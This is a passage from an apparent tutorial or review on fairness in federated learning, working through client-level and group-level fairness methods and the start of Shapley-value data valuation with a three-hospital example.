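where $F_k(w)$ is the model's loss on client $k$'s data and $p_k$ is the client's weight, normally its share of all records. Suppose the hospitals' training could end at either of two models:

| | Loss at A | Loss at B | Loss at C | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
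| Model 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Model 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The weighted average loss is lower for model 1, because C's loss has only a tenth of the total weight. Model 2 would halve C's loss but raise each large hospital's loss by 0.10.

The clients' shares of the records may also misrepresent the people who will use the model. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) gives the example of a hypothetical federation whose data come mainly from expensive phones, 70% of them owned by software engineers and other technical people. If only 5% of all phone users are technical, the average loss is the wrong thing to minimise.

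Client selection can also make the shared model unfair. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Emulating Full Participation*, point out that the model tends to work better for clients that the server selects often. Some servers pick the clients with the highest losses, which speeds up learning but leaves other clients out for long stretches. The paper proposes making each round's selection resemble the whole federation and selecting clients with similar data about equally often.

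### Agnostic federated learning

Mohri and colleagues replace the fixed weights with the least favourable ones. Their method solves

$$\min_w \max_a \sum_k a_k F_k(w) ,$$

where the weights $a_k$ are not negative and add up to one. It is "agnostic" because the developer does not know which mixture of clients the model will face. If any mixture is possible, the worst one puts all its weight on the client with the highest loss, so the method minimises the loss of the worst-served client. It would choose model 2, whose highest loss is 0.40.

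Training resembles a game between two players. One changes the model's parameters to lower the weighted loss, and the other shifts weight towards the clients on which the model does badly. At the end, the algorithm averages the parameters from all the steps.

An example from one of the paper's proofs shows a benefit and a drawback of agnostic training. Every case at client 1 has the label "yes", half the cases at client 2 do, and nothing in the records distinguishes the cases. If the clients have equal amounts of data, standard training gives every case a 75% chance of "yes", so the loss is 0.29 at client 1 and 0.84 at client 2. Agnostic training predicts 50%, and both losses are 0.69. The worst loss falls by about 0.14, but client 1's loss more than doubles. More data would not change this, because the two methods optimize different objectives.

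Mohri and colleagues also split a census dataset into 413 people with a doctorate and 32,148 without, and trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000. With standard training, the model was right for 82.1% of people overall and 69.6% of those with a doctorate. Agnostic training raised accuracy for doctorate holders to 71.5% but lowered overall accuracy to 80.1%. A model trained only on the 413 doctorate holders was right for 73.6% of them, so the worst-served group would have been better off with its own model.

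The method works best with a few large clients. Its guarantee about new data depends on the size of the smallest client, so a key part of the hospitals' margin of error is as wide as if they had only C's 1,000 records. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) calls the guarantee loose for federations of phones, which typically hold a few hundred examples each. When there are very many clients, Mohri and colleagues suggest treating clusters of them as single units. Large disparities can also remain, as *FAIRVAR* (2025) notes, because an objective based only on the highest loss does not limit the differences among the other clients.

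### q-fair learning

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, wanted something adjustable between the average and the worst case. They took the idea from wireless networks, where an operator who maximises total traffic may leave some users with poor service. Their objective is

$$\min_w \sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1} F_k(w)^{q+1} .$$

With $q = 0$ this is the ordinary weighted average, and with a large enough $q$ it becomes agnostic federated learning. In between, a larger $q$ gives more weight to clients with higher losses. The gradient of client $k$'s term is $p_k F_k^q \nabla F_k$, where $\nabla F_k$ is the gradient of its ordinary loss, so each client's gradient is weighted by an extra factor of $F_k^q$. If two clients have the same number of records and losses of 0.8 and 0.2, the first gets 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as much weight as the second at $q =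 1$, and 4² = 16 times as much at $q = 2$.

At model 1's losses, hospital C gets 10% of the total weight at $q = 0$, 31% at $q = 1$ and 64% at $q = 2$. The weights adjust during training, and C's share at $q = 2$ falls to 16% once the losses reach those of model 2. For this pair of models, $q = 1$ is just enough to favor model 2, with a total of 0.0485 against 0.0500 for model 1.

The training procedure, q-FedAvg, changes federated averaging only slightly. Each selected client multiplies its update by its loss to the power $q$ and sends the result to the server with one extra number. The server divides the sum of the updates by the sum of the extra numbers. This keeps the steps to a sensible size, so developers do not have to search for a new step size each time they change $q$.

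Li and colleagues compared $q = 0$ with a tuned value on four datasets:

| Dataset | Tuned $q$ | Average accuracy | Worst tenth of clients | Best tenth of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.3% → 87.7% | 43.0% → 69.9% | 95.7% → 94.0% |
| Synthetic data | 1 | 80.8% → 79.0% | 18.8% → 31.1% | 100% → 100% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1 | 65.1% → 66.5% | 15.9% → 23.0% | 100% → 100% |
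| Shakespeare text | 0.001 | 51.1% → 52.1% | 39.7% → 42.1% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

The variance of accuracy across clients fell by 45% on average. The vehicle result was by far the best of the four, and on the tweets the worst-served clients still got only 23% accuracy. The tuned values ranged from 0.001 to 5, so developers can't assume that a value that works in one federation will work in another. They have to train several models and compare them on held-out data.

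On the census data, q-fair learning reached 74.4% accuracy for people with a doctorate and agnostic learning 73.0%, a difference well within the variation between agnostic runs. Li and colleagues also tried selecting all clients with equal probability. This made accuracy across clients more even than q-fair learning did on the training data, but less even on the test data. They suspect that equal-probability selection overfits clients with very few records, whereas q-fair learning gives a client less weight once its loss is small.

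### Ditto: a personal model for each client

A high loss can also mean that a client's data are bad. *Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) tested TERM, an improved version of q-fair learning, on handwritten characters. TERM's average accuracy was 80.9% with clean data. When a fifth of the devices had random labels, its accuracy on the honest devices fell to 63.6%, compared with 77.3% for plain averaging. TERM gave the corrupted devices more weight because the model fitted them badly. If C's doctors had recorded many wrong diagnoses, q-fair training would push the model shared by all three hospitals towards repeating them.

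Ditto avoids forcing one model on everybody. The clients train a shared model $w^*$ in the usual way, and each also trains a personal model $v_k$ by solving

$$\min_{v_k} F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_k - w^* \rVert^2 .$$

The second term penalises distance from the shared model. At $\lambda = 0$ the client trains only on its own records, and as $\lambda$ grows the personal model approaches the shared one. Suppose one parameter is 0.478 in the shared model, the best value for C's records is 0.10, and C's loss is half the squared distance from 0.10. C's personal value is then $(0.10 + 0.478\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.13 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.29 at $\lambda = 1$.

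In each round of Ditto, a selected client trains the shared model and returns its update, as in federated averaging. It then trains its personal model on its own data, with a penalty for distance from the current shared model, and keeps that personal model local. Ditto therefore needs no extra communication, and the personal models do not affect the shared one.

For a simple problem in which every client estimates one number from $n$ noisy measurements, Li and colleagues derive the best setting. Without attackers, it is

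$$\lambda = \frac{\text{variance of the noise}}{n \times \text{variance between the clients' true values}} .$$

Clients should rely more on the shared model when they have little data or resemble one another, and more on their own data when they have a lot of it or differ greatly. The same $\lambda$ gives both the lowest average error and the most even errors across clients.

Their experiments with clean data gave these average accuracies, with the standard deviation across clients in brackets:

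| | Images of clothing | Handwritten characters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 91.1% (8) | 80.4% (11) |
| Each client alone | 87.6% (10) | 62.8% (15) |
| TERM | 90.9% (7) | 80.9% (11) |
| Ditto | 94.3% (6) | 83.4% (9) |

Across all the datasets tested, Ditto cut the variance by about 10% relative to TERM and raised accuracy by 5 points. Much of the benefit comes from personalisation itself. When each client continued to train the finished shared model on its own data, accuracy on the handwritten characters was 81.5%, compared with 83.6% for Ditto, and the two methods nearly tied on photographs of celebrities.

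Results from 2026 are mixed. *FL-MedSegBench* (2026) compares methods for outlining structures in medical images, and recommends personalised methods like Ditto for protecting the worst-performing institution, possibly with slightly lower average performance. Rankings varied widely between datasets. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026) fine-tuned language models and found almost no benefit from Ditto. On three text datasets, the worst-served client's score with Ditto was within a few hundredths of its score from training alone, and much worse than its score with plain averaging. Varying $\lambda$ a hundredfold did not help. The paper attributes this to the smallest client having only about twenty training examples, too few to support a personal model. C has 1,000 records, so its case looks closer to the medical one, but the hospitals should compare Ditto with both plain averaging and local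 training before adopting it.

Researchers also use summary scores that make large gaps look small. *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) reports Jain's index, which for $K$ clients with accuracies $x_k$ is $(\sum x_k)^2 / (K \sum x_k^2)$ and equals 1 when all the accuracies are the same. On skin images, plain averaging scored 0.945, Ditto 0.951 and the paper's own method 0.958. On another medical dataset, plain averaging scored highest, at 0.999. But three hospitals with accuracies of 90%, 90% and 60% would score 0.97. The lowest accuracy and the average together are more informative, and also show when a method has evened out the results by making the best-served clients worse off.

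### Egalitarian and proportional fairness

All these methods assume that clients' results should be about equal. Donahue and Kleinberg (2023), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, set this ideal beside a rival one, and calculate how far ordinary model sharing satisfies each. Egalitarian fairness limits the ratio between any two clients' errors:

$$\frac{\mathrm{err}_i}{\mathrm{err}_j} \le b \quad \text{for all clients } i, j .$$

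At $b = 1$ all errors are equal. Proportional fairness ties errors to the number of samples $n$ that each client supplies. For every pair with $n_i \le n_j$ it requires

$$\mathrm{err}_i \le \alpha \cdot \frac{n_j}{n_i} \cdot \mathrm{err}_j .$$

At exact proportionality, a client with a fifth as much data as another has five times the error, as it would if no client shared anything. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the small client does better than that. The definition only caps the small client's error, so two clients with equal errors easily satisfy it, even though the larger one might feel that it got nothing in return for its data.

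To compute errors exactly, Donahue and Kleinberg use a simple task. Each client wants to estimate its own true average, such as the average blood pressure of its patients. Individual measurements vary around that average with variance $\mu_e$ (the noise), and the true averages vary between clients with variance $\sigma^2$ (the bias variance). If the clients combine their estimates in proportion to sample size, as in federated averaging, client $j$'s expected squared error is

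$$\mathrm{err}_j = \frac{\mu_e}{N} + \sigma^2 \cdot \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} n_i^2 + \left(\sum_{i \ne j} n_i\right)^2}{N^2} ,$$

where $N$ is the total number of samples. The first term is the noise, which shrinks as the clients pool more data. The second is the penalty for using a model that reflects other clients' patients.

Suppose two hospitals have 20 and 100 samples, with a noise of 10 and a bias variance of 0.05. Together they have 120 samples, so the noise term is 10/120 = 0.083 for both. The small hospital's bias term is 0.05 × (100² + 100²)/120² = 0.069, and the large hospital's is 0.05 × (20² + 20²)/120² = 0.003.

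| | 20 samples | 100 samples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error alone | 0.500 | 0.100 | 5 |
| Error with the shared model | 0.153 | 0.086 | 1.77 |

Both hospitals gain, and the small one gains far more. The ratio is 1.77, which is some way from equality (1) but much further from proportionality (5).

Donahue and Kleinberg prove three main results about such cases:

- The client with more data always has the lower error, but the ratio cannot exceed $2c + 1$, where $c$ is the largest client's sample size divided by $\mu_e/\sigma^2$. Here $\mu_e/\sigma^2$ is 200, so $c$ is 0.5 and the ratio can be at most 2. No smaller bound holds in general.
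- If every client is at least as well off with the shared model as alone, then $\alpha$ is at most 1, and small clients do at least as well as proportionality implies.
- If each client gets its own best-weighted combination of everyone's estimates, $\alpha$ is always at most 1. In the example this lowers the errors slightly, to 0.143 and 0.086.

The condition in the second result matters. With the same noise, a bias variance of 1, and samples of 6 and 40, the errors are 1.73 and 0.251. Their ratio is 6.9, compared with 6.7 under proportionality. But both hospitals would do better alone, with errors of 1.67 and 0.250, so neither has a reason to join.

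The theorems cover expected squared error when estimating averages. They extend to linear regression when samples greatly outnumber the quantities to estimate, but nobody has proved them for the kind of model that flags patients. They also assume that all clients are always available and that the clients' true values come from one common distribution. Here A and B resemble each other and C differs from both, so the formula would understate C's disadvantage. The amount of data also matters. If A, B and C had 4,500, 4,500 and 1,000 samples, with a noise of 10 and a bias variance of 0.05, C's error would be 0.062 with the shared model and 0.010 alone, and A and B would also do better alone. The ceiling on the ratio would be 46, which is too high to offer any protection. When hospitals have plenty of data and differ in real ways, there is a case for personal models or for not federating.

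### Lack of resources or lack of effort

Donahue and Kleinberg do not recommend one ideal for every case. In one of their examples, a hospital has little data because it is poor, perhaps after a history of discrimination and unequal access to technology. Equal errors are then a reasonable goal, and it may even be right for the poorer hospital to get the lower error. In another, two hospitals have similar resources, but one has spent much more of its budget on collecting good data. Giving both the same error ignores that effort.

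The hospitals cannot tell which case applies from the number of records alone, but they could compare the records each supplies with the number of eligible patients it treats. If C has treated 1,000 such patients and supplied 1,000 records, it could not have supplied more. If it has treated 5,000, the other hospitals can fairly ask why most of the records are missing, though the reason may be a shortage of staff.

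Even proven laziness is a weak reason to give a hospital a worse model, because its patients would bear the consequences. Taik and colleagues make this objection to schemes that give low contributors worse models. They add that such schemes can penalise a client because its data differ from the majority's, which would be C's situation. Where effort deserves a reward, the hospitals can pay for it with money rather than with a better model.

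### What the studies tested

Most evidence on fairness between clients comes from artificial federations. For their review of 121 papers, Taik and colleagues searched DBLP, a bibliography of computer science, for work up to December 2024 on federated learning and fairness or bias. They removed duplicates, items that were not research papers, and papers that used "bias" in an unrelated sense. For each remaining paper they recorded the motivation, the definition of fairness and whom it concerned, the stage of the process that the method changed, and the datasets. The classification required judgement, as they acknowledge. They identified five pitfalls:

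1. Researchers describe only a server and its clients, and leave out the patients, doctors or regulators behind them.
2. They cite hospitals or banks as the motivation and then test on simulated clients or unrelated data.
3. They treat protecting the system from free riders as if it were the same as protecting the people it serves.
4. They adjust a single stage, often the selection of clients or the averaging, and neglect others, such as the choice of what to predict.
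5. They consider one kind of fairness at a time, although a real federation may need several.

Fewer than 10% of the papers tested their methods on data from the domain they addressed. Health care was the most common motivation for work on performance fairness, yet only five such papers used domain-specific data. Most divided up standard image collections and simulated disadvantage with unbalanced classes or rotated pictures. Only one of 26 papers on contribution fairness ran experiments on data relevant to its stated application. The early work on agnostic learning, q-fair learning and Ditto fits this pattern, since its "clients" included types of clothing and people with doctorates. The 2026 benchmarks on medical images are a better guide for hospitals, but they cover outlining and classifying images, which is a different task from flagging patients based on their records.

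### Equal hospitals, unequal patients

The fifth pitfall directly affects the three hospitals. Suppose they adopt Ditto and each hospital's personal model is right for 90% of its patients, so performance fairness is perfect. C's model is right for 90% of minority patients and 90% of the others. The models at A and B have each learned from only 100 minority patients, and each is right for 60 of those 100.

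| | Minority patients | Other patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 100 | 3,990 of 4,400 | 90% |
| B | 60 of 100 | 3,990 of 4,400 | 90% |
| C | 540 of 600 | 360 of 400 | 90% |
| Total | 660 of 800 (82.5%) | 8,340 of 9,200 (90.7%) | 90% |

Minority patients get a wrong answer almost twice as often as other patients, but comparing the hospitals does not reveal this. Group fairness measures, such as equal opportunity, would need a separate check even if accuracy were the same in every cell. None of the performance fairness methods requires A to split its results by ethnicity, although doing so would reveal a 30-point gap in accuracy even among 100 patients.

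## Checking group fairness when the data stay with the clients

Group fairness in a federation can be global, comparing groups across all clients combined, or local, comparing them within each client. A model can be fair in one sense but not the other, and a correction aimed at the global gap between groups can widen the local gap, and vice versa.

### The global gap and the local gaps

Let $\hat Y = 1$ mean that the model flags or selects a person, and let $A$ be the person's group, $C$ their client and $Y$ their recorded label. For demographic parity, the global gap between groups $a$ and $b$ is

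$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a) - P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = b) ,$$

and the local gap at client $c$ is the same difference among that client's people only:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a, C = c) - P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = b, C = c) .$$

For equalized odds, the comparison is between people with the same label. If $\mathrm{TPR}_a$ and $\mathrm{FPR}_a$ are the true and false positive rates in group $a$, the gap is the larger of the two differences:

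$$\max\bigl( |\mathrm{TPR}_a - \mathrm{TPR}_b| ,\; |\mathrm{FPR}_a - \mathrm{FPR}_b| \bigr) .$$

The local version uses the rates among client $c$'s people only.

A group's global rate is the average of its rates at the clients, weighted by the share of its members at each client. If two groups are distributed differently across clients, equal rates at every client do not guarantee equal global rates. Suppose client 1 selects 50% of its 900 people in group $a$ and 50% of its 100 in group $b$, while client 2 selects 10% of its 100 people in group $a$ and 10% of its 900 in group $b$. Both local gaps are zero, but the clients together select 450 + 10 = 460 of the 1,000 people in group $a$ and 50 + 90 = 140 of the 1,000 in group $b$, so the global rates are 46% and 14%.

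Selection rates can also be equal globally but unequal at each client. If two clients each hold half of each group, and one selects 60% of group $a$ and 40% of group $b$ while the other selects 40% and 60%, the global rate is 50% for both groups, but each client has a gap of 20 points.

Equalized odds behaves in the same way. Suppose that 10% of the hospitals' minority patients and 20% of the others are ill, and that the shared model works worse at hospital C for everybody:

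| | Ill minority patients flagged | Other ill patients flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 (80%) | 704 of 880 (80%) | 0 |
| B | 8 of 10 (80%) | 704 of 880 (80%) | 0 |
| C | 36 of 60 (60%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 0 |
| Total | 52 of 80 (65%) | 1,456 of 1,840 (79%) | 14 points |

No hospital treats its minority patients worse than its other patients, but minority patients still fare worse overall because most of them go to hospital C. In this case the remedy for the group gap is a better model for C, which C's managers already wanted.

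Both gaps are valid measures. A regulator responsible for the whole network would look at the global gap, and a patient choosing between doctors at one hospital would care about the local one.

### Measuring the global gap without the records

Since the server cannot see who belongs to the minority, the hospitals have to measure the gaps themselves. Each can compute its own local gap if it records ethnicity. For the global gap, the hospitals have to combine their figures, and they can do this without revealing them. Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, split the gap into parts that add up. The hospitals first total their ill patients in each group, 80 and 1,840 in the table. Hospital $k$ then computes

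$$m_k = \frac{\text{ill minority patients flagged at } k}{80} - \frac{\text{other ill patients flagged at } k}{1840} .$$

This gives −0.283 at A, −0.283 at B and +0.424 at C, which add up to −0.141, the 14-point gap.

The hospitals send these numbers by secure aggregation. In a simple version, each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. The random numbers cancel in the sum, so the server learns only the total. The protection is weaker with only three hospitals, because A can subtract its own figures from a published total and learn the combined figures of B and C.

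Clients can also add random noise to their counts to provide differential privacy, which means the published figures would be almost as likely if any one patient's record were missing. Smaller values of the parameter $\varepsilon$ give stronger protection. With the usual Laplace noise, the error in a single count has a standard deviation of about $1.4/\varepsilon$ patients. This hardly matters at $\varepsilon = 1$, but at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it is 14 patients, which is more than the number of ill minority patients at A.

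None of this works if a hospital does not record ethnicity. The hospitals' lawyers would need to judge whether masked totals are compatible with the EU's ban on passing on sensitive data.

### How one client's bias reaches the others

Federated training can itself change the gaps. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, treated the 50 US states and Puerto Rico as 51 clients with 1,000 training records each. They compared models that each state trained alone, a federated model and a model trained on the pooled records. For income prediction, the average local gap between the sexes in equalized odds was 14.6 points for the states' own models, 17.7 for the pooled model and 19.8 for the federated one. The federated model was more accurate than the states' own models, at 78.5% against 73.8%, so a state that compared only accuracy would have preferred it.

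States whose own models were most biased generally got a fairer model from the federation, while those whose own models were least biased got a less fair one. Chang and Shokri also recomputed the shared model in each round without one state's update, to see how the gaps in other states changed. Including the more biased states tended to widen those gaps.

The bias spread to other clients through a small part of the model. Sex was one of the inputs, and 104 of the 1,792 parameters acted on it directly. Local training in the biased states increased these parameters, and averaging passed the increase on to every client. In the hospitals' case, suppose one parameter lowers the score of minority patients, and local training sets it to −1.0 at A and B and to 0 at C. The weighted average is −0.9, so C's patients get almost the full penalty although nothing in C's records supports it.

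When Chang and Shokri shrank the 104 parameters to a tenth of their size, the gap fell from 19.8 to 5.0 points, while accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 77.9%. This repair is harder if developers leave the sensitive attribute out of the inputs, because the bias is then not concentrated in a few parameters.

Federation can also improve fairness. In the same experiments, the federated model was fairer than the states' own models at predicting public health coverage and employment, for both sex and race. The race gap for employment fell from 37.4 to 23.7 points, about as much as it did when the records were pooled. *FADE* (Bendoukha, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2025) found that opposite biases in the updates can cancel out when averaged, leaving a fairer overall model. But averaging can also create a gap. *Achieving Fairness Across Local and Global Models in Federated Learning* (2024) describes a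 case in which every client trains a locally fair model but the combined model is unfair.

One response is to federate only with similar clients. *Friends in Unexpected Places* (2024) groups clients by their local fairness as well as their data. This improved local fairness over plain averaging and performed about as well as existing methods designed for local fairness.

### Reweighting the clients

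FairFed was an early attempt to reduce the global gap. Each client first corrects for bias on its own data, for example by reweighting its records. The server then changes the clients' weights in the average. If $F$ is the global gap, $F_k$ is client $k$'s local gap and $\Delta_k = |F - F_k|$, the new weight is

$$\omega_k^{\text{new}} = \omega_k - \beta\left(\Delta_k - \text{average of all } \Delta_i\right) ,$$

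where $\beta$ sets how strongly fairness affects the weights. If a client has nobody in one of the groups, its local gap is undefined, and the method uses the difference between its accuracy and the global accuracy instead.

This rule gives more weight to clients whose gap is close to the global one, not necessarily to those with a small gap. Suppose the global gap is 10 points and the local gaps are 12 at A, 12 at B and 2 at C. The local gaps differ from the global gap by 2, 2 and 8 points, an average of 4. At $\beta = 1$, the weights of A and B rise from 0.45 to 0.47 and C's weight falls from 0.10 to 0.06, although C has the smallest gap.

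Ezzeldin and colleagues tested FairFed on Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, with men and women spread very unevenly across clients. The gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 17.4 to 1.7 points, and accuracy fell from 83.5% to 83.0%. The benefit varied on data with natural divisions. With the 50 US states and Puerto Rico as clients and race as the sensitive attribute, the gap fell only from 6.2 to 5.0 points. In a test predicting stress from wearable sensors, with three groups of hospital nursing staff as clients, the gap between men and women fell from 19.9 to 0.4 points. Accuracy, which was already only 56.7%, fell to 55.6%.

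### Choosing the fairest allowed error rates with a linear program

Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, limit both gaps at once and leave the training alone. The clients train a model by federated averaging, then count how often it is right for each group and label and send these frequencies to the server. The server looks for the best set of rates $z^y_{ac}$, where $z^y_{ac}$ is the share of people with label $y$ in group $a$ at client $c$ whom the final predictor should get right. It solves

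$$\max_z \sum_{y,a,c} P(Y=y, A=a, C=c)\, z^y_{ac}$$

subject to

$$\Bigl|\sum_c P(C=c \mid Y=y, A=1)\, z^y_{1c} - \sum_c P(C=c \mid Y=y, A=0)\, z^y_{0c}\Bigr| \le \varepsilon_0 , \qquad |z^y_{1c} - z^y_{0c}| \le \varepsilon_c .$$

The objective in the first line is overall accuracy. For every label, the constraints cap the global gap at $\varepsilon_0$ and each client's gap at $\varepsilon_c$. The objective and constraints are linear in $z$, so a standard solver finds the optimum quickly.

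The rates must also be achievable. The method allows any random mixture of the model's answer and fixed answers, such as always flagging or never flagging. This keeps the problem small, but it can level down, meaning that it equalises rates by making one group worse off without helping the other. Suppose that the model at C flags 64 of the 80 ill majority patients, 36 of the 60 ill minority patients and 5% of healthy patients in each group, and that C must equalise its true positive rates. Raising the minority rate from 60% to 80% would require flagging a random half of all minority patients regardless of their records, which would lead to hundreds of needless tests. The program therefore lowers the majority rate to 60% by clearing a random quarter of majority patients regardless of the model's answer. C then misses 16 more ill majority patients and finds no additional ill minority patients.

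The experiments covered three kinds of data. Local gaps are averages over the clients.

| Data, clients and measure | Global gap (points) | Local gap (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult; 2 clients, with and without a doctorate; demographic parity by sex | 22.6 → 0.3 | 28.7 → 3.9 | 84.5% → 81.0% |
| Public health coverage; 50 states; equal opportunity by race | 6.2 → 0.1 | 10.3 → 4.1 | 77.8% → 76.4% |
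| Skin images, 4 diagnoses; 5 age groups; equalized odds by sex | 19.8 → 5.6 | 42.1 → 11.3 | 75.4% → 69.4% |

When Duan and colleagues capped only the global gap on the health coverage data, that gap fell to 0.1 points, but the average local gap rose from 10.3 to 16.3 points. Checking only the overall figures would have missed this increase.

Accuracy falls more when clients' populations differ. On the skin images, cutting both gaps from 30 points to 5 reduced accuracy by 5.5% of its initial value when every client had the same share of women, and by 8.1% when the shares ranged from 10% to 90%. The clients' frequencies reveal something about their patients, so the paper also tested the method with noisy statistics on Adult. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a strong privacy setting, the local gap was 7.6 points and the global gap 7.2, compared with 1.9 and 1.5 without noise. Both were still far below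 the uncorrected gaps.

### Moving the thresholds: LoGoFair and FedFACT

Random answers are unnecessary if the clients can adjust the thresholds on the model's scores. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoGoFair*, derive the most accurate classifier that keeps both gaps within set limits. For demographic parity, their result works out to a threshold for group $a$ at client $c$ of

$$t_{a,c} = \frac12 + s_a\left(\frac{\lambda}{2P(A=a)} + \frac{\mu_c}{2P(A=a, C=c)}\right) ,$$

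where $s_a$ is +1 for one group and −1 for the other. The number $\lambda$ corrects the global gap and is the same everywhere, and $\mu_c$ corrects client $c$'s local gap. Clients find $\mu_c$ on their own data and send the server only their updates for $\lambda$, in repeated rounds.

Because the group's share is in the denominator, the threshold moves further for the smaller group, where a change affects fewer people. At hospital A, which has 100 minority patients and 4,400 others, the local correction moves the minority's threshold 44 times as far as the majority's. At C, where the minority is the larger group, it moves the majority's threshold 1.5 times as far as the minority's. This fits a result in *pFedFair* (Lei, Gong and colleagues, 2025). Even if the records predict the label in the same way at every client, the best classifier under local demographic parity can differ between clients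 with different majority groups. A single shared model is then less accurate than it could be.

With five clients on the Adult dataset and a limit of one point for both gaps, LoGoFair reduced the global gap from 17.6 to 2.0 points and the worst client's gap from 19.2 to 4.9. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 82.1%. Even with both limits set to zero, the worst client's gap was 4.4 points, because thresholds fitted to one sample of people do not exactly balance a new sample.

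*FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) offers two versions. One adjusts the scores after training and extends the approach to more than two classes and groups. The other gives each mistake during training a penalty that depends on the person's group, label and client, and raises or lowers these penalties as the gaps change. The classifier it produces does not need the person's group as an input, which helps because separate thresholds are illegal in some settings.

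Their comparison ran several methods on the same splits, with demographic parity as the measure and the worst client's gap as the local figure:

| Method | Adult: accuracy | Global gap | Worst local gap | COMPAS: accuracy | Global gap | Worst local gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 84.5% | 17.7 | 23.1 | 69.7% | 27.7 | 35.9 |
| FairFed | 80.7% | 9.8 | 14.3 | 59.4% | 10.1 | 10.2 |
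| Duan and colleagues | 81.1% | 2.6 | 5.9 | 64.5% | 5.9 | 9.4 |
| FedFACT, during training | 82.0% | 0.1 | 4.0 | 61.2% | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| FedFACT, afterwards | 82.7% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 67.3% | 1.4 | 6.4 |

Adjusting scores after training worked best on both datasets, except for the global gap on Adult. Making decisions without group membership reduced accuracy only slightly on Adult but by 8.5 points on COMPAS, compared with 2.4 for adjusted scores. FedFACT's own developers ran the comparison, and neither dataset consists of medical records.

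### Correcting one attribute and missing another

Most of these experiments correct for a single attribute with two values. *FeDa4Fair* (Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues, 2025) built datasets in which clients have different fairness problems. In one, the largest demographic parity gap was by sex for 22 US clients and by race for 29. The data are a stress test, since the researchers deleted records to enlarge the gaps.

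Two existing correction methods, both aimed at sex, reduced the sex gap at every client. At most clients, the race gap was smaller than under plain averaging but larger than in the model the client trained alone. The corrections therefore helped the federation as a whole without making membership worthwhile for every client. In a second dataset, which kept five racial categories, more clients ended up with the small "other" category as the worst-treated one. Heilmann and colleagues call the general problem an "illusion of fairness", in which the shared model looks fair on average but remains unfair at individual clients.

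### What a checker should report

A fairness report should include at least the global gap, each client's own gap, the number of people behind every rate and a margin of error. For equalized odds, the report needs the numbers of ill and healthy patients in each group. Each gap should have a sign showing which group does worse, because absolute values hide cases where clients' biases run in opposite directions and cancel out. The report should also give the worst local gap alongside the average. Duan and colleagues report the average and the other two papers report the worst, so their local figures cannot be compared directly.

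In the hospitals' table, the global gap of 14 points has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so it is probably real but could be small. The local gap of zero at C has a margin of 16 points, and the margin at A and B is 25 points because each has only ten ill minority patients. These figures assume that the hospitals test on every record. If they test on only a fifth of their records, A has two ill minority patients in its test set, and its local gap is best reported as "unknown".

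Small clients also inflate the worst-case gap, since the largest of many noisy gaps will be large even if the model is fair on every client. The FedFACT experiments used two clients on COMPAS and five on the other datasets so that each client had enough people for a local estimate. A federation with dozens of small clients can combine similar ones when it computes the worst-case gap, and should report which ones it combined.

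It also helps to report the gap for the model each client could have trained alone, measured on the same test patients. Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025) point out in *Benefits of the Federation?* that clients who see no improvement on their own data lose their reason to take part. If C's gap is larger with the shared model than with its own, C's managers need to know before they agree to another round of training.

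## Setting the criteria for a fair valuation of data

The managers still need to know how much credit each hospital should get for the shared model. Contribution fairness requires measuring what each hospital's records added, and the obvious methods give different results. Counting records would give C a tenth of the credit, while measuring how much worse the model gets without each hospital's records would give C 60% in the example below. Researchers have mostly tackled this by listing conditions that a fair division should meet and then looking for rules that meet them.

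### Training as a cooperative game

In game theory, a cooperative game consists of a set of players and a function that gives the worth of every coalition of them. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao et al., 2019) treats model training as such a game. The players are the data contributors, and the utility function, $v$, assigns each coalition the score of a model trained only on that coalition's data.

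Suppose the hospitals test on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, so that a model that flags nobody is right half the time. Let $v$ be the points of accuracy gained over that 50%. The hospitals then need seven models, one for each possible coalition:

| Coalition | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 20 | 20 | 4 | 22 | 26 | 26 | 28 |

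A and B have such similar patients that pooling their data gains only 2 points over either hospital's data alone. C's model is poor on its own, but C's records add 6 points to anyone else's. A player's marginal contribution is the change in score when the player joins a coalition, so C's marginal contribution to A is 26 − 20 = 6.

### Four axioms

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed conditions for dividing the worth of such a game among the set $N$ of all players, where $\phi_i(v)$ is the share of player $i$.

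| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | $\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i(v) = v(N)$ | The shares add up to the whole gain. |
| Symmetry | If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ without $i$ and $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$ | Players who add the same to every coalition get the same. |
| Null player | If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$ | A player who never adds anything gets nothing. |
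| Additivity | $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$ | Shares in two games add up to the share in the combined game. |

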